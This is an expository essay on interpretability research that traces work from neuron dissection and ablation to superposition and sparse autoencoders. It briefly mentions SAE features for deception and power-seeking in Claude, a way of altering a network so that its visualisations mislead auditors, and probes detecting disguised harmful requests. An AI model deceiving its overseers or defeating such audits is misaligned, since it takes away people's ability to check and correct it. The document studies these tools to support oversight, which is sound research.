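IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, a dog covers 300, and the two regions share 50, the score is 50 ÷ 350, or about 0.14. Bau's team added up the pixels over the whole collection and counted a unit as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they overlap over about 8% of each region's area. The team reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

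The measure let them test Szegedy's claim directly. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to recognise scenes, and applied a random rotation to the layer's activations. With two units, a 45-degree rotation works like this:

new₁ = (a + b)/√2, new₂ = (b − a)/√2

Rotating a layer's activations replaces its neurons with mixtures of them. If one neuron detects lamps and another detects beds, a mixture of the two responds to both. The rotation loses no information, and the network gives exactly the same answers if the next layer first undoes it. If every direction were as meaningful as every other, the number of concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same after the rotation, but it fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it by less.

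The result is strong evidence that training aligned concepts with individual units in this network, at least for concepts in the collection. It also shows that a network can work equally well without this alignment. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy rose slightly.

A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), helps explain what Szegedy's team had seen. It compares the best single units with the best mixtures of units for the same concepts. For one concept, heads, the mixture's top images looked very consistent, but the mixture scored lower than the single unit over the whole collection. A few top images can therefore make a direction look more meaningful than it is.

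Units can match concepts that were not among the training labels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found units matching "tree" in networks trained to classify or generate scenes, though "tree" was never a training label. But a match between a unit and a concept is only a correlation, and the network might make little use of the unit when it produces its output.

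### Whether nameable neurons matter more

To find out what a network uses, researchers can switch parts of it off, a procedure called ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a score for how strongly it preferred one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for leopards and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then set units to zero one at a time in three image networks and measured how much performance fell.

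Morcos and his co-authors found that selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers. Networks that had memorised random labels, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, also relied more on single units than networks that had learned real patterns. Morcos and his co-authors warned that studying highly selective units, or the images that excite them most, might mislead people about how networks work.

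Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and agreed about overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class. Removing a unit that responded to beds from a scene network lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because a drop of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

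Zhou's team found that, for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Chance alone would produce some drop in the worst-hit of 365 classes, but it would not explain why removing the waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on its worst-hit class. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by over 40 points on average, whereas removing random units made hardly any difference.

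The reply doesn't overturn Morcos's measurements, but it makes the warning much weaker. A unit that is unimportant for images in general can still be important for images of bedrooms, and that should matter to anyone who wants to know how the network recognises bedrooms. Morcos and colleagues had also acknowledged that they tested selectivity for whole classes, such as "bus", and not for features that several classes share, such as wheels.

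Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because the rest of the network learned to work with them present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make this objection in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* and describe their own alternative, which was to add a penalty on class selectivity to the loss so that networks learned to work without it. Accuracy fell little and sometimes improved. So one network may depend on a bed unit to recognise bedrooms, while another recognises them just as well with the information spread over many units.

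### Whether the pictures help people predict a neuron

A good account of a neuron should let someone predict what will excite it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could do this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed ten participants nine reference images that strongly excited a unit in Inception and nine that excited it least. In some trials these were synthetic images made with the 2017 method, and in others ordinary photographs. The participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would excite the unit more.

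People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images did carry information. With photographs, which Borowski's team had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that Olah's team had picked as especially clear gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. This counts against a common suspicion that published visualisations work only because researchers choose the clearest neurons.

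Photographs may have had an unfair advantage over synthetic images, since the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that people want to know how networks treat natural images, and that advocates of synthetic images had promised a more precise view of what a unit detects. A more serious limit is that each question paired one of the photographs that most excited the unit with one of those that excited it least. The scores are therefore close to an upper bound, and they don't show how well people would do with the ordinary images in between.

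In a later paper, *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, several of them from the same group, asked whether a network processes a visualisation of a cat the way it processes a photograph of one. They visualised units in Inception's last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. For every earlier layer, they compared the activations from the visualisation with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 was the typical match between two photographs of the same class and 0 the match between photographs of different classes.

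The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, a synthetic cat and a real cat activated units no more alike than photographs of a pizza and a cat did. The visualisation therefore activates the same final unit largely through different processing, so it is a poor guide to how the network recognises a cat in a photograph. The experiment covered only last-layer units, and visualisations of units in the middle of the network might be better guides. The team also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, which makes them less useful to outside auditors.

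Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on feature visualisation, which looks for the input that gives a unit its highest activation, and sometimes the one that gives its lowest. Suppose a unit takes one input between 0 and 1, and its activation is 0 at one end and 1 at the other. Halfway along, the activation could be 0.1 or 0.9, even if it never falls as the input grows. The theorem shows that in neural networks generally, for any rule that predicts a unit's activations from its extremes, there is a unit with those extremes on which the rule is somewhere wrong by at least half the unit's range, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint.

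Like the theorem on attributions by Bilodeau's team, this theorem concerns the worst case. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, which shows that the units in a trained network are not the worst case. The theorem still rules out relying on a visualisation without other knowledge of the unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always looking at real images as well.

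### The charge that the field relied on intuition

Leavitt and Morcos saw these disputes as signs of a general problem. They thought researchers trusted pictures that gave a strong feeling of understanding, seldom measured anything or tested their methods on people, and, above all, made few claims that an experiment could prove wrong. A striking image of what activates a neuron encourages the viewer to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the image is typical of the neuron, that the neuron does one definable job, and that the whole network works the same way.

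Leavitt and Morcos showed how to make a claim testable by rewriting it several times. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function cannot be disproved, because nobody can say what it would mean for them not to be the foundation. The claim "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some proves little. Their strongest version predicts that removing a neuron that responds to, say, curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and that removing a more selective neuron should reduce it more. It also includes the rival hypothesis that the network relies mainly on mixtures of neurons, in which case removing a mixture that represents curves should do more harm than removing any single neuron.

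This is a fair standard, and the best work on single neurons already came close to it. Bau's team stated two competing hypotheses about rotation and ran an experiment that could have supported either. Zhou's team showed that removing a more selective unit did more damage to accuracy on particular classes. Leavitt and Morcos themselves praised a study in which Bau and others controlled whether windows or people appeared in generated images by changing sets of units. Their criticism applies more to the galleries of visualisations than to these experiments.

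Olah, by then at OpenAI, had defended a different approach some months earlier. His team saw interpretability as a natural science, in which researchers study one network at length and make empirical claims that stand until someone refutes them. Borowski and colleagues quote the team's claim that features "can be rigorously studied and understood". In 2020 the online journal Distill opened a series of articles on this programme. The series introduction acknowledged the scepticism about neurons, proposed going through Inception's roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time to see what would happen, and invited critical comment from neighbouring fields.

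Detailed study can produce claims as testable as those Leavitt and Morcos asked for. The claim that a neuron detects curves, for example, predicts how it will respond to thousands of new images. But someone tests the prediction only by examining the images that don't fit it, including those that excite the neuron less strongly, which galleries of top images leave out.

### The neuron for cats and cars

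Olah's team also reported the evidence most awkward for its own programme. Its March 2020 essay *Zoom In*, which began the series, is mostly optimistic, but it warns against assuming that every neuron will yield a neat concept if studied long enough. Networks often contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in Inception, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info, an educational site, the neuron was not detecting something cats and cars have in common, as far as anyone could tell.

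Others had seen hints of this. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes units in the later layers of an image network that seemed to combine quite different kinds of image. For one unit, the optimisation produced the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever it started. The paper presents this as a sign of how little anyone knew about what those units did. In 2020, Mu and Andreas also reported vision neurons with unrelated triggers, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

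Neurons that respond to unrelated things had been easy to miss because the standard tests were not designed to find them. Network Dissection gave each unit only its highest-scoring label, so it would have counted a unit that matched both cats and cars as a detector of only one of them. Borowski's participants could have scored well on the same unit even though it had no single meaning, because if the reference photographs showed cats and cars, they only had to choose the new photograph that contained either.

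*Zoom In* calls polysemantic neurons "a major challenge". They make it harder to understand a network by studying one neuron at a time. When the cat-and-car neuron activates strongly, researchers cannot tell from that alone whether the network has found a cat or a car. A strong connection from it to a later neuron might pass on evidence of a cat, a car, or both. Ablating it might damage the recognition of both, so it would not show how the network uses either one. Researchers could still list each thing that excited the neuron, but they could no longer assume that 10,000 neurons meant 10,000 concepts. If networks represent more features than they have neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, such neurons would be common, and a complete list of neurons would not be a list of what the network represents.

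## Whether language models store concepts in tangled form

By 2020 researchers knew that some neurons respond to unrelated things, but nobody had shown why training would produce such neurons. In September 2022 Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* and demonstrated it in very small networks. They argued that a network often has more features worth representing than neurons, so it represents the features with overlapping patterns of activation. A neuron that belongs to the patterns for both cats and cars will respond to both.

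This became the standard account of why language models are opaque. It held that single neurons might have no clear meaning, but that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If a layer has 512 neurons, its activations are a list of 512 numbers, and a direction is a fixed combination of changes to those numbers, such as raising neuron 3 by 0.2 and lowering neuron 7 by 0.5. The further the activations go along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. This changed the claim that models are opaque, because someone who knew all the directions could tell which features were present in the layer, and how strongly, even if its neurons had no clear meaning.

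### Three features in two dimensions

The toy model starts with a list x of n features, most of them zero for any one input. It compresses them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU, the rule used in AlexNet's neurons, replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and each entry of WᵀW measures how much two directions overlap. Training adjusts W and b so that x′ comes as close as possible to x.

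Suppose there are three features and two dimensions, and b is 0. Three arrows of length 1 can be placed in a plane 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5.

| Active features | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly, because the values for the other two come out as −0.5 and ReLU clips them to 0. When two are active, the model recovers each at half its true value. When all three are active, they cancel out and the model recovers nothing.

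Whether sharing directions reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the rest. The alternative to sharing is to give two features perpendicular directions, leave out the third, and guess its average. If p is 1%, the expected squared error is about 0.00015 with the triangle and 0.0099 with the alternative, about 65 times as large. If p is 50%, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25. Without the clipping, the triangle's error at 1% would be 0.015, worse than leaving a feature out, which is why purely linear networks do not use superposition.

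Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern by training networks. A network with two dimensions and five features of varying importance represented only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it arranged all five in a pentagon. In other experiments, networks computed with features they had packed together, approximating the absolute values of more features than they had neurons.

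This kind of packing should work well for language, since most passages don't mention any given person or place. Large networks also have far more room than the triangle suggests. A space with n dimensions can have only n directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but the number that are nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

These results show that superposition can happen, and roughly when. Elhage's team wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, though some observations fitted the model. For example, Inception has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. Theorists still use the model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation, in which every feature has a direction, from partial representation, in which the network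 packs some features together and leaves others out.

Elhage's team also set the goal of listing every feature in a network, which might let researchers show that certain kinds of computation, such as deliberate deception, do not occur in it. The team called any method that could produce such a list a solution to superposition.

### Whether features are directions

The goal depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that features are directions. The classic evidence comes from representing words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives something close to the list for "queen", as if gender were a direction. Theory also gives a reason to expect directions. Networks mostly multiply and add, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

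An apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis came from a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. The model seemed to track the state of the board, but not along directions for black and white pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that it did use directions, for "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites this exchange as support for the hypothesis.

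The result supported the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, but it also shows how hard that hypothesis is to refute. A researcher who finds no direction for a concept may have described the concept wrongly. Elhage's team acknowledged that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They also had trouble defining "feature". They settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular. Some concepts may not suit single directions. The days of the week repeat, for example, so a circle, which takes two dimensions, would represent them more naturally than a line.

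Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so they are not proof of it. Bricken's team first tried to build language models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. A network with one neuron that can only be on or off shows why. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the neuron with two unrelated meanings, without any superposition. In 2026, other researchers argued more broadly that the field had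 blamed superposition for too much.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

After that attempt failed, researchers could still take an ordinary trained model and look for its feature directions. This requires recovering a long list of feature strengths from a shorter list of activations, which is feasible if nearly all the strengths are zero. In the triangle, two numbers were enough to recover three features as long as only one feature was active.

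A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to do this. It takes a layer's activations x, computes a strength fᵢ for each of a large number of candidate features, and rebuilds x by adding up their directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the constants cᵢ and b, and the directions dᵢ, which have length 1, to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

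The first term in the autoencoder's loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. After training, people or another language model name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

λ sets the balance between the two terms. If an activation consists of a single feature with strength a, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs a − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ at 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9 and a strength of 0.05 becomes 0. A larger λ gives shorter, more readable lists of features but discards more of what was in the layer. With λ at 0, the autoencoder could reconstruct everything by copying the neurons, which would explain nothing. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, but they involve the same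 tradeoff between readability and accurate reconstruction.

### Four thousand features from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the pieces of text in the training data, but 81% of those that activated this feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they forced it to a high value, the model continued a list of numbers with Arabic. These last two tests are the most convincing, because the autoencoder had learned only from activations,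 with no information about how the rest of the model used them.

The team had picked this feature because it was easy to test, so they also checked random ones. A rater scored features and neurons on how well they could be explained, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12, meaning the rater had a confident and consistent one. In an automated version of the test, Claude read a description of each feature or neuron and guessed which next words it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by a group working in parallel, came to a similar conclusion.

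The number of features depended on the size of the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. A still larger autoencoder had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken's team conjectured that there is an ideal set of true features, and that small autoencoders give a coarser summary of it. The splitting is equally consistent with there being no definite set, and the team took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description.

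Anthropic was more confident in its announcement, saying that for the first time it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. This was a big claim to base on a one-layer model, but Anthropic could test it on larger ones.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported results from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a piece of text.

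Some of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and in photographs, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to bugs in three programming languages but not to a similar misspelling in ordinary English. When the team set this feature to a high value, Claude predicted an error message for code that worked. When they set it far below zero, Claude predicted the output that broken code would have given without the bug. In the most famous demonstration, they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

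These experiments show that the features are connected to the model's behaviour and are not only patterns in the text. They are weaker evidence of what a feature does at ordinary strength, because a feature that dominates the output when set to ten times its normal maximum may usually be one of many small influences.

Templeton and colleagues described several limits of their work. Of the 34 million features, 65% never activated in a sample of 10 million pieces of text. The team could check that the Golden Gate Bridge was usually present when its feature was active, but found it much harder to measure how often the feature failed to activate when the bridge was mentioned. They also found features for deception and for seeking power, but warned against reading much into this, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. They wrote that they had not shown any feature to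 be useful for safety. In the abstract of a version posted in May 2026, they added that the list of features is incomplete and that there is a lack of rigorous ways to check whether features faithfully capture the model's computations.

Olah was more optimistic in public, telling the New York Times that many challenges remained, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that presenting the research this way encouraged others to overclaim. He accepted that Olah's team had listed the remaining problems well, but thought that headline results such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had helped convince some people in government and industry that interpretability was solved or soon would be. Others blamed those who misreported the research, above all the venture capital firm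 Andreessen Horowitz, which had told governments that the black-box problem was resolved.

Casper's criticism of the wording was reasonable. The headline is true if it means that some of the features are interpretable, but a reader could easily take it to mean that researchers can now interpret large models. The paper included the qualifications, but a legislator was unlikely to see them there.

### What reconstruction leaves out

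One way to find out how much an autoencoder misses is to put its reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activations and see how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

(loss with layer zeroed − loss with SAE) ÷ (loss with layer zeroed − original loss)

The 4,096 features from the one-layer model recovered 79% of the loss, and a version with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. In large models, however, such figures can make an autoencoder look much better than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and destroying a layer's activations raises it to 12. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.24 has then recovered 98% of the loss. But if loss falls with training compute as compute^−0.05, a loss of 2.24 is what the model would have reached with a tenth of its training compute.

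OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reported that passing GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. It also reported that many of the autoencoder's features were still hard to interpret and activated with no clear pattern. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued that this was about the best result anyone had reported, that most autoencoders probably did worse, and that people outside the field did not realise this. He added that tracing a computation through several layers would mean inserting several autoencoders, which could reduce performance further.

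His estimates for other autoencoders were rough, because few papers reported enough to convert their scores. Defenders of the method accepted the problem but doubted it was the right test, since a tool can miss most of a model and still find the feature someone needs. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adjusted the language model to work better with the autoencoder. That can reduce the loss, but it changes the model that researchers set out to explain.

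### Tests against simpler methods

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of usefulness in which they tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. For comparison they used a linear probe, which is a linear model that takes the activations as its inputs. A linear probe needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests to learn its weights, and it doesn't explain those weights.

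The DeepMind team expected autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental details of the training examples. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test requests were disguised with tricks that the training examples did not contain. Others, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters, only looked harmful.

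The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

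Others had similar disappointments. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for settings in which autoencoders should help with detection, and found that simple methods could match them. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong rival method. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for steering with AxBench, a benchmark released in January 2025, and found that telling a model in the prompt what to talk about worked better than forcing its features. The bridge demonstration was good evidence that the feature meant something, but it didn't show that autoencoders were the best way to control a model.

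DeepMind's team responded by giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. They wrote that autoencoders were unlikely to be a game-changer soon and plausibly never would be, and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They also doubted that models contain a definite set of true concepts. Anthropic, by contrast, had said in 2023 that the remaining obstacle was mainly engineering.

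Smith and colleagues recognised a weakness in this result as evidence about opacity. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may work by mixing many concepts. The autoencoder could then be describing the model correctly and still perform worse than the probe. Defenders of autoencoders can add that a linear probe finds only what its user already knows to look for, whereas an autoencoder can reveal things nobody had thought of. In the DeepMind project, for example, the autoencoder's features revealed that harmful and harmless training examples differed in trivial formatting, such as ending in brackets, and the team cleaned up the data before running the comparison. Kantamneni's group found that simpler methods could uncover such flaws too, though it did not rule out other uses for autoencoders.

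### Random networks and known answers

A more basic doubt is whether the features describe what a model has learned. In 2023 Bricken's team adapted the randomisation test that Adebayo's team had applied to saliency maps. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature", and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would have.

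In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that autoencoders trained on random transformers got automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained ones. These scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature will be active, so a feature that only responds to the word *file* can score highly. A random network still receives different numbers for different words, so an autoencoder can recover the words even though the network has learned no concepts. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model learned to use the feature.

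The best reply is that researchers have also tested some features by their effects. A random network has not learned to write Arabic, so a feature that makes a model write Arabic must reflect training. This reply applies to the Arabic and bridge features, but not to the millions of features that nobody has tested this way.

Nobody knows the correct list of features in a real language model, so nobody can count how many an autoencoder has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter, but it should be the easier case because there was a true list of features to find.

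Newer autoencoder designs have fixed some faults. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers, so a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake". Smith and colleagues thought that the Matryoshka autoencoder, which makes a fairly small change to the training loss, had made substantial progress on absorption. They kept autoencoders as one of several tools, chiefly for exploring puzzling behaviour.

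Because features share neurons, a model's weights also connect features that have nothing to do with each other, and even a perfect list of features would not remove this difficulty. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Anthropic's Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole. Anthropic turned to attribution graphs, which trace the model's computation for one example at a time, mainly to avoid interference weights.

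## Whether the neurons of language models can be read directly

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had given up on reading a language model's neurons one at a time. Much of the evidence for giving up came from two 2023 projects. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started one of those projects, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are readable after all.

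### The evidence against neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of what activated it. Then, using only the description, it predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of new text. The description's score measured how closely these predictions tracked the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

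The project covered all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Cammarata now says that about 1.7% of the neurons are interpretable by the project's most generous measure, which would be about 5,200 neurons.

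The method was partly to blame. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4's descriptions covered only what made a neuron fire, not what effect the firing had. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and a description of its inputs would be the same in both cases.

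The best descriptions also turned out to be worse than their scores suggested. Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested two implications of taking each description literally. A neuron that stands for a concept should fire on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others, and changing its activation should change how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates in the first test, and the neurons they described had little or no effect in the second.

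The other project was Anthropic's study of a one-layer model. A single co-author scored the neurons on how well they could be explained, and the median score was 0 out of 14. Bricken and colleagues showed him examples from 11 equal intervals of each neuron's activation range, from zero to its maximum, because many neurons seem to have one meaning at the top of their range and several lower down. One neuron in the model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

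A model with a single layer of 512 neurons is much smaller than the ones people use. OpenAI's scores had been lower for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain, so there was little reason in 2023 to expect that bigger models would be easier to read.

### A second look at the cat and the car

Cammarata published his essay on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). By then he had left OpenAI for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire had already described its hopes for the field in *On optimism for interpretability*, and a finding that models are easy to read would help its business. However, Cammarata was contradicting work he was known for. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

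Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image network that contains the neuron for cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together because they lack space, since the smallest networks would then do so most.

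This is good evidence that InceptionV1's design caused the mess in its last layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, and changes in architecture can also make neurons harder to read. In 2017, Bau's team found that batch normalisation, also meant to improve training, reduced the number of neurons that matched a concept.

Cammarata also reinterprets the two examples that had persuaded many researchers. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Earlier accounts had found nothing that cats and cars share. His explanation can be tested. If he is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes with no cat or car in them, but not to a photograph of a cat without a visible V.

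The other example was a circuit, a set of connected neurons that carry out one computation. *Zoom In* had shown a car detector feeding into a group of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that pattern, so the network was not storing anything there. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

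If he is right, the case for superposition in image networks loses its best-known example. The case depended heavily on that single real example because the toy models of Elhage's team showed only that superposition can happen.

Cammarata attributes most neurons that seem to have several meanings to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts responding to cases similar to the ones it first detected, and then to cases similar to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training would probably think the spelling pattern and the phrase were unrelated.

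This idea is risky because a determined person can link almost any two things by a chain of small steps. Checking a chain means watching neurons during training to see whether their meanings appear in the order it requires. Cammarata says he has done this and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. But a neuron with a sensible history can still be ambiguous. An engineer who sees the "iy" neuron fire can't tell from that alone whether the text is about home repairs.

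### What the 90% counts

The essay's most quoted figure is Cammarata's estimate, from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. AlexNet's neurons could not output a negative number, but those in Qwen and many other recent models can:

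activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and g and u are two sets of weights. The first factor acts as a gate, which is close to zero when g·x is well below zero and close to g·x when g·x is well above it. The second factor can have either sign. If g·x is 2 and u·x is 3, the activation is about 5.3, and if u·x is −3 it is about −5.3. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the model's running list for that piece of text. Positive and negative activations therefore push the running list in opposite directions and can serve different functions.

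Counting poles makes neurons look more interpretable than counting whole neurons does. If every neuron had two unrelated functions, one for each sign of its activation, all the neurons would be polysemantic, but every pole would have a single function. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because the rest of the model can respond differently to the two signs, but it means that the figure of 90% for poles is not directly comparable with the 2023 figure of 1.7% for neurons. The models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" also changed between the two measurements.

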